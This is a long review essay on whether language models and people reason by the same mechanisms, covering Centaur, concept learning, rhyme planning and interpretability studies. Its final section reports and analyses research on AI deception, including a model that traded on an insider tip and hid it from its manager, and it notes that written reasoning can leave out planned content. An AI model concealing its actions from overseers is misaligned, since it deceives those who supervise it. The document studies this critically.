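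Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises. A model could then learn to associate validity with truth without copying human mistakes. People might learn the same association from the arguments they hear. If so, the bias would have a common cause in what people and models learn from, but they could still store and use the association in different ways.

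### Centaur

Binz and colleagues aimed to predict human choices in general, including mistakes. They collected transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than ten million choices, in a dataset called Psych-101. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's next choice, and called the resulting model Centaur. In their 2025 *Nature* paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they argue that psychology needs an integrated theory of the mind, since a theory such as prospect theory offers insight into how people make choices but not into how they learn, plan or explore. They present Centaur as a step toward an integrated theory because it predicts participants' choices across many kinds of experiment, including some unlike those in its training data. They also report that fine-tuning made the model's internal activity more similar to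 human brain activity.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accept that Centaur predicts behavior well but deny that this makes it a model of cognition. They accuse Centaur's defenders of an "ascription fallacy", which means explaining a system's human-like output with the theory that explains the same output in people. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match people's choices, so we would expect it to match them whatever mechanism it uses. The critics add that a match with brain activity can arise because people and the model received similar descriptions of the same task.

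They also tried to reproduce Centaur's results with other systems on the two-step task, in which a participant's first choice affects which options are likely to come up next. Psychologists use it to study whether people plan ahead or simply repeat choices that paid off. The critics gave other language models a description of the task, without tuning them on human choices. Some of these models fitted human behavior about as well as Centaur, with no statistically significant difference. Models without the tuning also matched brain activity about as well as Centaur did.

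This is a serious problem for any claim that tuning on Psych-101 gave Centaur a human-like mechanism, since models without the tuning did about as well, but it is less of a problem for the broader claim that language models work like people. The comparison systems are also language models, and someone who thinks language models share mechanisms with people would expect several of them to fit human behavior, although Da Pelo and colleagues regard these systems as cognitively implausible because of how they are built. A more decisive comparison would use a program whose steps are known and clearly not human. If that program fitted people's choices equally well, a good fit would hardly be evidence of a human-like mechanism.

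### Learning what "wudsy" means

Loo and colleagues also tuned a model on human responses, but they checked more closely what it had learned. They used an experiment in which people learn a made-up adjective such as "wudsy". Participants see a few shapes of different sizes and colors, guess which are wudsy, learn the right answers and move on to the next set. The hidden rule might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set". The experiment had 112 rules, with about 22 people and 75 objects for each.

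Before tuning, Google's Gemma 7B labeled 79.5 percent of the objects correctly, compared with 77.4 percent for people. The researchers tuned one copy of it on people's answers and another on the correct answers. The copy tuned on correct answers became very accurate, but its responses accounted for only 58 percent of the variation in how people labeled new lists of objects. The copy tuned on people's answers accounted for 85 percent, more than the best earlier model, which has logical operators such as "and" and "not" built in. The copy's accuracy also tended to drop at the same objects as people's did, often ones that contradicted the best guess up to that point.

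The fit was just as good for 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the tuning, so the model hadn't simply memorized how people respond to each rule. But the fit didn't extend to rules about the most or least common color in a set, concepts absent from the tuning rules. The model also stayed near chance on "same color as another object", which people learned well.

The psychologist David Badre says this study suggests that the networks rely on "similar underlying computations" (The Brown Daily Herald, *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*). Jake Russin, another researcher at Brown, is more cautious, because the model may only have learned to imitate people.

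The drops in accuracy support a limited version of Badre's view, because we would expect them if both people and the model form a hypothesis and revise it when it fails. But many different procedures could do that, and Loo and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the model resembles people in its basic logical concepts, in how it revises its hypotheses, or in both.

### Describing one method and using another

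A model's account of its own reasoning may not match the mechanism it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by parallel paths, part of the motley mix of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe. But Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when they asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

Claude could give this explanation without being dishonest. Its training text contains many explanations of how to add, nearly all written for people, and none that describe what happens inside Claude. It could learn to explain addition from those texts and learn to perform it separately. Anyone who compared only Claude's answer and explanation with a schoolchild's would see that they matched and wrongly conclude that Claude used the same method.

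A result from Loo and colleagues seems more favorable to such explanations. They asked GPT-4 to state its current rule for "wudsy" before labeling each new set of objects. For rules that needed only "and", "or" and "not", its labels agreed with its stated rule 96 percent of the time, and the researchers infer that the two came from a common representation. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 read the rule it had just written and applied it. Its accuracy on the last quarter of the objects was also lower when it had to state a rule (93 percent) than when it only gave labels (99 percent), which suggests that stating a rule changed how it did the task.

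People's explanations of their own reasoning can also be unreliable. In the original experiment, participants' descriptions of their rules were generally much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be using. A mismatch between explanation and method therefore doesn't distinguish models from people, and neither a model's explanation nor a person's is good evidence that models and people use the same method.

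### Equal scores and different weaknesses

Psychologists can learn more by changing a task and seeing whether people and models have trouble with the same changes. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, invented puzzles that were unlikely to appear in training text. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c, and "circle" with C C. The solver must say what goes with "oval". The answer is c c, because lowercase marks the stretched version of each shape.

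In a harder puzzle, the symbols depend on facts about each word. "Horse" and "cat" go with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. To complete "human" with two asterisks, the solver must notice that the number of symbols is the number of legs and that asterisks are for mammals. On puzzles of this kind, the best model did at least as well as people in every version, and better in the versions people found hardest.

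On the first kind, the best models also reached human levels in several versions, but reordering the rows or adding an irrelevant one, such as "pillow" with "A P", affected them more than it affected people. Musker and colleagues conclude that the models probably use different mechanisms from people. This is reasonable, though a different sensitivity to distraction could also come from the same method combined with a different kind of memory or attention.

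Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates two skills that an overall score combines. Each of four buttons shows a red or green light when pressed. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others do so 50 percent of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then names the button that favors red.

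Each press changes the odds in a way that can be calculated exactly. At the start, every button has a 25 percent chance of being the special one. If button A shows red, its probability becomes

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.375

If it shows green, the probability falls to about 0.06. The best strategy is to always press the most probable available button and to name the most probable one at the end. A player who follows this strategy wins 67.8 percent of the time.

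Forty-six people each played 100 games and won about 61 percent. The best models, including GPT-5 mini, did about as well. The researchers then calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the best possible conclusion from the evidence that player had collected. This let them separate losses due to poor choices of which button to press from losses due to poor conclusions.

After writing out long reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did. But every model was worse than people at choosing evidence, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. A model that matches people's overall score must therefore make up for poorer evidence by drawing better conclusions from it. In the eight models that the researchers tested both with and without long reasoning, long reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage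 points on average, but the losses from poor evidence by only 3.0.

They also fitted a mathematical description to all the players' choices, including how quickly older evidence fades and how closely choices follow beliefs. On these measures, longer reasoning made models more like people. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, internal activity followed the quantities the description predicted from round to round. This is better evidence than behavior alone. But, as with any probe, an experimenter would have to change the activity to find out whether the model uses it to choose buttons.

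### How a task could be done

Some researchers doubt that models reason as people do but still think models can teach us about people. Musker and colleagues suggest that models may offer a how-possibly explanation of human analogy, as the oil droplets did for de Broglie's theory, but probably not a how-actually one. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* similarly argues that a model may show how a language task could be done without showing how people do it.

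A how-possibly explanation can refute a claim that something is impossible. Since the 1980s, some cognitive scientists have argued that a neural network can't account for logical thought unless its designers build logical structure into it. Gemma's success at learning rules counts against that view, even if people learn them differently. Roman Feiman, who co-authored the study, told The Brown Daily Herald that it changed his mind.

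Futrell and Mahowald describe another case. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes first in the sentence. The rule depends on the sentence's structure, not its word order. In an early study, McCoy and colleagues trained networks to form questions, and the networks learned the wrong rule, based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later trained networks on the same sentences with a more realistic objective, and these networks learned the structural rule. This shows that a learner can get the rule from those sentences without having it built in.

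Language models' success at analogy doesn't show that children learn analogy the same way. The models generally need far more text than a child hears, so their success may depend on something children lack. Musker and colleagues conclude only that this success raises the burden of proof for theories that posit special inborn machinery for analogy.

A model can also suggest a hypothesis about people that nobody had thought to test. When the true rule was "the unique object that is a blue circle", GPT-4 described it as "small blue circle", which fitted 98 percent of the labels it had seen. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also string together simple features instead of using concepts such as "unique". Confirming this would require testing people, for example by showing them a set with two small blue circles. Someone who had learned the true rule would reject both circles, while someone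 who had learned the approximation would accept both.

### The case for a close resemblance

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argued on the podcast Mindscape that language models are our "cognitive cousins". He reasoned that brains and language models both learn by predicting what comes next, and that many basic features of human thinking follow from learning to predict.

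Sripada points to subtle patterns that psychologists documented in people long before language models existed, and that models also show. Both people and models stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which "raced" first seems to be the main verb, and both recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Psychologists know some of the mechanisms behind these effects in people, and Sripada takes the same effects in models as a sign of similar mechanisms. He gives little weight to the strange mistakes that models make, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", which they do because they read tokens and rarely deal with single letters.

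We may learn little new from the similarity on the sentence about the horse. Any reader that takes in words from left to right and commits to an interpretation early will have trouble when the last word contradicts it, and language models process text in that order by design. The effect confirms that people and models share this general feature, but it doesn't show how each one recovers.

Oh and Linzen (2026, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*) argue that models are becoming less like human readers because they know much more than people do and can recall exact words from many pages earlier, which people can't. A model might still favor the beginning and end of a list, but if its recall is near-perfect, forgetting is unlikely to cause that preference the way it does in people.

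Sripada's best evidence comes from inside Gemma 2B, a small model trained only to predict text. His laboratory gave it a task comparable to the Stroop task, in which people find it hard to name the color of the ink when the word spells a different color, because they read the word automatically. The prompt gave a rule that swaps red and blue, followed by "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is". The researchers found one set of pathways that pushed toward the habitual answer, "red", and another that applied the rule. Further training could strengthen the habit, with the effects psychologists would expect. Making the rule very long weakened the pathways that applied it, and hurt performance only when the rule and the habit disagreed.

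Sripada connects this to dual-process theory, with the habit as fast thinking and the rule as slow thinking. The experiment does more than match behavior, because it traces separate causes inside the model and changes them. But he also says that psychologists don't know in detail what steps slow thinking consists of in people, only when it develops and which brain areas are active. The comparison can therefore establish that people and Gemma both have a habit competing with an instruction. Nobody can test whether they apply the instruction by the same steps until someone works out what the human steps are.

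## Planning a rhyme and choosing it at the last moment

Rhyming is simple enough that researchers can state two rival mechanisms for it and look for both inside a model. The second line of a couplet has to end with a word that rhymes with the first line and makes sense. A model could plan, choosing that word before it starts the line and writing toward it, or improvise, choosing a word that rhymes only when it reaches the end of the line.

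Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have planned this line by choosing "rabbit" first, because rabbits eat carrots, and then building a sentence that ended with it, or it could have improvised by writing "His hunger was like a starving" for its sense and only then choosing "rabbit" because it fit. Because models write one token at a time, the researchers expected to find improvisation.

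A reader can't tell from the couplet which mechanism produced it. A large collection of couplets would help a little, since an improviser should reach the end of a line and find that no rhyming word makes sense there more often than a planner would. But the difference could be small, because an improviser with a large vocabulary would rarely get stuck and a planner might plan badly.

The two mechanisms should produce different activity inside the model. If Claude plans, it should represent candidate last words before it begins the line, and swapping one candidate for another should change both the last word and the words leading up to it. If Claude improvises, it may already represent the sound it has to match at that point, but it has not yet chosen a word that could be swapped.

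### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) divide planning that a model doesn't write out into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write other words that prepare for the planned one.

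A model can represent a later word in advance without choosing the words before it to lead up to it. After reading "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and it may fail to say "Austin" later if researchers delete that representation. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so it hasn't planned backward from "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence for both parts of planning. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model doesn't need to plan. Backward planning is the better test for rhymes, because even a model that improvises has to carry the rhyme sound from the first line to the end of the second.

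### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues built a more interpretable substitute for Claude, in which 30 million learned features replace parts of its layers. They then traced which features led to "rabbit". At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line-break token. The "rabbit" features raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

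Because this trace describes the substitute, the researchers tested it on Claude itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" from another poem. They tried this change at one token after another, and it affected the last word only when made at the line break.

The planned word also affected the middle of the line, which is an example of backward planning. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

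In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70 percent of the time. One poem opened with the moon's gentle light, and Claude's original second line ended in "night". With the "green" feature added, Claude instead wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a line that leads up to "green". If the change had only made "green" more likely as the next word, Claude would probably have written that word immediately.

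The experiment is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often the model does so by itself. The 70 percent figure measures how often Claude uses a word that researchers plant. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Claude may have improvised, or it may have planned words for which their tool had no feature. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successful cases.

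Another team at Anthropic repeated the test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in English and another to turn the descriptions back into activity. The description of the activity at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then turned both versions back into activity and steered Opus with the difference. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

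The tool's descriptions also included invented details, such as lines of verse that weren't in the prompt. Reusing the same couplet is another problem, because Anthropic had published it in March 2025. If it was in Opus's training data, "rabbit" might have been active at the line break because Opus had memorized the line. But memorization wouldn't explain how Opus could write a line leading to "mouse".

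### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Outsiders can't examine Claude's internals, so most of the follow-up work uses models whose weights are public. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in *What's the Plan?*. They averaged a model's activity over lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token.

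Adding it to the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it to the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Changing the rhyme by steering the model at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would also end on a different sound. The words leading up to the rhyme are more informative. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the third word on.

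To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, deleted the last word of each, and had the model complete them without seeing the first lines. If the model had originally planned for a line to rhyme with "sick", its new ending should still tend to rhyme with "sick". All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme, they produced the new rhyme at similar rates.

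Shared subject matter might explain part of this, since a line about the moon will often end in "night" whether or not the model planned it. The steered lines make this explanation less likely because they followed first lines written for a different rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan, though more weakly than larger ones.

### Forward planning without much backward planning

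Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest got "an" right more than 80 percent of the time.

Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an", and deleting them made "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold helped when models had wrongly chosen "a". This included the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which therefore seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. In a similar task, smaller models could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

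In couplets, the models planned much less. The largest rhymed about 60 percent of the time, but it usually began the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. This is close to improvisation, except that the model retrieves the sound a few words before the rhyme.

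Steering at the end of the first line made the larger models use a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which counts as forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen then checked whether the steered lines led up to the new rhyme better than the original lines did. They deleted the last word of each line and let the model finish it while still steering toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often with both sets of lines, so the earlier words in the steered lines had not made it noticeably easier to reach.

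Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and did find backward planning. Their results may differ from Hanna and Ameisen's because the tests differed. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the words of the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, which may have been enough to produce the new rhyme after almost any preceding words. The first test could therefore detect slight preparation that the second would miss.

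Hanna and Ameisen did find hints of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before it wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer models in ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase leading to the word.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

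In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested separately whether models have information about the coming rhyme at the line break and whether they use it there. They studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the second line's last word from either the line break or the first token after it. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the line break was clearly more informative only in the largest models. In Gemma 3, it was more informative at every size, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest.

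They then patched in activity from a poem with a different rhyme, at all layers of one token. The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme:

| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The largest Llama model therefore has information about the rhyme at the line break but relies on the last word of the first line instead. In Gemma 3 27B, a few attention heads copy the rhyme to the line break about halfway through the layers, and later layers use it from there. Patching five of these heads produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for replacing all the activity at the line break in the best single layer. These figures come from only five pairs of poems, but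 the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is very large.

Size alone can't explain the difference. Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B, and Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma 2 9B from the line break. Something else about the Gemma models' design or training must matter, and nobody has identified it.

The models in the table are all networks of the same broad class, trained to predict text, and they write the same kind of couplet. Yet they carry the rhyme from one line to the next in different ways. People and language models have much less in common, so a rhyme that both can write is even weaker evidence that they share a mechanism.

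### A search for the plan in small models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (September 2026) took the experiment originally done on Claude and tried it on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin separates three claims that the original result combines: the intervention works at only one token, this token is the line break, and the model represents its planned word there.

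When the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word, the intervention worked at only one token. That token was almost always the last one in the prompt, and never the line break. Random features also had their largest effect there, though it was usually far smaller. A model that improvised its rhymes would show the same pattern, since any intervention that favors a word works best just before the model chooses it.

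Jacopin then had the models write the whole last line of a poem while steering them at the line break before it. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, adding the word "around" made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines without changing the rhyme. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymes with the "about" that ended the previous line. Claude, by contrast, had used an added word as the end of the line.

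Among lines that didn't contain the added word, the number ending in the new rhyme fell from 17 to 0. Across all 720 lines, the number rose from 21 to 38, which would have suggested some success, but some of these lines began with "around" and then repeated it or ended in "found".

The choice of features might have caused the failure. Lindsey and colleagues had traced their features backward from a finished line, but no tools were available to do this with Jacopin's feature sets. Jacopin instead searched for features that push a model to output a rhyming word. A feature that makes a model output "around" immediately may differ from one that represents "around" as a goal.

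Jacopin's last test replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activity at the line break, without using features. The replacement activity came from a poem that was identical up to that point, except for the last word before the break. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the test could have detected a success rate as low as about 1.4 percent. The activity at the line break did vary with the word before it, but replacing that activity had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

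### Not finding a plan

Jacopin says that the tests did not recover a plan, and avoids saying that they refuted one. How much a failed search counts against a plan depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance that a model plans at the line break, and that a search never reports a plan that isn't there. If the search misses half of all plans, finding nothing lowers the probability to

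(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.33

If it misses only 5 percent of them, the probability falls to about 0.05. Jacopin's search with features is more like the first case, since even Lindsey and colleagues, with a much larger set of features, found planned words in only half of Claude's poems. The patching test is more like the second case because it doesn't depend on finding the right feature.

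Even the patching test is evidence only against a plan at the line break, and only in Gemma 2 2B. A small model could prepare for a rhyme using information at the last word of the first line, as Maar and colleagues' results suggest. So the studies contradict one another less than their titles suggest. Maar and colleagues count as planning any early representation of the rhyme that influences the words before it, while Jacopin looked for a plan in one particular place.

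Searches for plans can also produce false positives. An earlier analysis by Jacopin reported that rhyme features were active just before the rhyme, but those features were inactive once the code read the model's activity from the correct place.

Rhyme may be the best-documented case of planning partly because it is the easiest to see. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), an earlier paper by Jacopin, reports looking for comparable features for computer code and cooking and finding none. Nursery rhymes and poems are common enough online for models to develop distinct features for rhyme sounds. Models might also plan code, but in a form that the tools used in the search can't separate out.

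Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme at the line break, but someone who had studied only small open models would probably have concluded that language models don't. Generalizing from Claude to Llama would also have given the wrong answer. This is a mild case of the extrapolator's circle, because researchers with access to the larger model can check directly whether it chooses the rhyme at the line break.

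### What would make it like human planning

Maar and colleagues cite several psychological studies showing that people plan words before they say them. A speaker is a better comparison for Claude than a poet at a desk, because neither Claude nor a speaker can take back a word once it has been produced. A poet can write the second line first or cross out a bad rhyme.

In one of the cited studies, Ferreira and Swets had people say sentences that required working out a sum. Hanna and Ameisen's models had a similar task when they chose "is" or "are" before giving the number of dogs. Researchers could give people and models the same sentences. If people started speaking later when the sums were harder, that would suggest they work out the answer before speaking. In a model, researchers could check whether the answer is active before the verb, then change the answer and see whether the verb changes.

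Claude had two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", active at once. Psychologists could stop people after the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and test whether they recognize both words unusually quickly. Reading "grab it" might speed up recognition by itself, so the psychologists should compare these people with others who read the same line but don't have to continue it.

Slips of the tongue also provide evidence about human planning. A speaker who says "a leading list" instead of "a reading list" must have prepared the "l" of "list" too early. Gemma wrote "Around the beach", which resembles such a slip, because Jacopin had added "around", a word the model wasn't otherwise going to end the line with. A relevant slip would have to happen without steering and involve a word that the model was already representing as the end of the line.

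If people and Claude matched on all these tests, we would have good reason to think that both choose a word early and then write or speak toward it, though they might choose it in different ways.

### From one word to a long task

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. Planning a long task takes many steps, with later ones depending on earlier ones. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) examines how many steps models can learn to plan in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Models managed more steps than earlier work had suggested, but did much worse than networks that Saparov and colleagues trained with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easy examples to harder ones. Even small networks trained this way planned at least 15 steps almost perfectly. The limit therefore seems to depend partly on what models discover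 for themselves, as well as on what such networks can compute.

Evidence that a model plans in one task may also be weak evidence that it plans in another. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the information about a rhyme forward, but these heads contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen similarly think that models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with tasks that are common in their training text.

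A model doing a long task can also write down its plan, reread it and revise it. The rhyme experiments show that a written plan may be incomplete, since Claude wrote a line to end in "rabbit" without mentioning the word beforehand. This matters to people who monitor models by reading their reasoning, although Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex hidden planning in Qwen3. The rhyme experiments don't show how well models write and revise written plans.

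Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the training method may also affect whether a model plans. In pretraining, a model that predicts "a" where the text has "an" still sees the correct word before its next prediction, so the mistake doesn't carry forward. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own earlier choices and is rewarded for the outcome, which may therefore encourage planning more. Maar and colleagues found that models with additional training as assistants scored higher on planning than versions without it, but they also rhymed better. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning on long tasks would test the suggestion more directly.

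## Deceptive behavior and deceptive mechanism

Shkolnikov's coin-flipping program looks deceitful in a quarter of its runs, although nothing in it aims to mislead anyone. Someone could weight the coins to make it look deceitful more often, but that pattern would come from the person's choice of weights, and the program would still have no intention to deceive.

Language models are far more complicated than two coins, but researchers can misread them in similar ways. Shkolnikov describes four such errors:

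| Error | What researchers observe | What they wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A model reports an earlier choice or reason | The choice or reason existed before they asked |
| Selection misattribution | A model makes a false statement | The model favored it over the true one |
| Utility misattribution | A model favors a false statement | It does so because misleading someone brings an advantage |
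| Emergence misattribution | A model deceives in a new situation | It developed the deceptive strategy by itself |

Shkolnikov tested for each of them in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

### A secret number and an equipment log

In the first experiment, the models saw ten numbered options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same internal state and couldn't have chosen different options in different runs. Yet when Shkolnikov later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt itself named a secret choice, the models assigned about 99.9 percent probability to that choice. This suggests that they could retain a secret choice but hadn't made one in the first experiment.

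Luo and colleagues asked models for their secret at several points in a game and inferred from the changing answers that the models' beliefs had drifted. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the models had not chosen a secret, and almost none when they had. The models also gave reasons for whichever option sampling had just produced, so an investigator who asks a model why it lied may get a reason that played no part in the lie.

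In the second experiment, the models read a log of twenty equipment events and answered questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Shkolnikov measured the probability of "Yes" and "No" before the program picked one. With ordinary sampling settings, the program could pick the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the true answer usually had the higher probability. That is roughly 5 percent of all Gemma's answers and 1 percent of Qwen's. Sampling can therefore explain an occasional false report, but it is a poor explanation of one that a model repeats in most runs.

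### What the manager already knows

The most favorable evidence for a deceptive mechanism comes from Shkolnikov's version of the stock-trading scenario. A trading system called Alpha has bought shares after a confidential tip, and its manager, Amy, asks about the trade. In one version of the prompt, Amy knows only what Alpha reports. In the other, she already knows about the tip. Shkolnikov measured

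concealment = P(concealing answer) / [P(concealing answer) + P(honest answer)]

If a model conceals the tip in order to mislead Amy, it should do so less when she already knows. Both models did. The table shows how many percentage points higher concealment was when Amy didn't know:

| Form of the question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" admits the tip | 59 | 25 |
| "No" admits the tip | 8 | 1 |
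| Average | 33 | 13 |

Neither the coin-flipping program nor a model that tended to deny things would show a difference. The large gap between the rows suggests that part of the effect is unrelated to honesty. If the influences add up, telling Gemma that Amy knew moved it about 33 points toward admitting the tip and another 25 toward answering "Yes", regardless of what "Yes" meant.

Even the 33 points may not be entirely due to what Amy knows. The sentence about her knowledge also states that someone told Alpha about the merger early, which is the honest answer to the question. Repeating a fact in the prompt could make a model more likely to confirm it. A follow-up experiment varied Amy's records and whether she would read the report, but it didn't establish that the models were responding to what she would believe. In a useful control, the prompt would instead state that a colleague who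 never speaks to Amy knows about the tip. This would repeat the fact without making Amy harder to mislead.

Shkolnikov also told Alpha to maximize quarterly returns. A model pursuing that goal should conceal the tip more when concealment protects the gains and less when it forfeits them. When "Yes" admitted the tip, the instruction raised Gemma's concealment by 12 points where concealment protected the gains, but also by 3 points where it forfeited them. Qwen's rose by 9 and 4 points. The instruction seems to have made the models write like a certain kind of trader rather than work out which answer would make more money. This evidence is tentative because the models didn't reliably pass checks that they understood which answer would cost Alpha money.

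The last experiment tested where the strategy comes from by comparing prompts that gave Alpha a goal and a reason to hide the tip with prompts that also told it to attribute the trade to public analysis. Adding the strategy raised concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. So the models concealed less when they had only a goal and a reason, though they might still devise a strategy themselves in other circumstances.

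A strategy's origin matters less to the question of shared mechanism than Shkolnikov's emphasis on it might suggest. A child who learns to lie from an older sibling is still lying, and Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system. The origin is relevant to whether a model has goals of its own, which is a separate question.

### The original stock-trading study

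In the original experiment, published in 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put GPT-4 under pressure with messages about the company's poor results, then had an employee offer it a tip that company policy forbade it to use. In some runs it traded on the tip and, without being told to lie, gave its manager another explanation. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, quote a line from its written reasoning: "I can't admit to acting on insider information".

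The study showed that a model trained as a helpful assistant could conceal misconduct without being told to. Scheurer and colleagues described their single scenario as an existence proof and acknowledged that it couldn't establish how often this would happen in real use. How often GPT-4 made the trade depended heavily on whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged such conduct.

The researchers didn't measure the probability GPT-4 assigned to the honest answer before sampling, and their settings allowed a good deal of randomness. An early sampled step could also influence everything after it. Once GPT-4 had written that it couldn't admit to the tip, that sentence was part of the text it was continuing.

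The written reasoning is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because it came before the report and could have helped cause it. Researchers could test whether it did by replacing the written plan with a sentence in favor of telling the truth and checking whether the report changed. If it did, that would show that the concealment followed from the plan. They still wouldn't know how GPT-4 arrived at the plan. Stories about guilty traders often include the trader's thoughts, so a model imitating those stories would write such thoughts too.

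### Washoe, Nim and the search for scheming

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider the stock-trading study, among many others, in their critique of research on scheming, which they define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", and seemed to have invented a new phrase. Francine Patterson reported that a gorilla, Koko, had learned more than a thousand signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded every interaction and counted what Nim signed. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest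 "sentence" was 16 signs asking over and over for an orange. The data fitted a simpler explanation, that Nim kept signing until someone gave him what he wanted.

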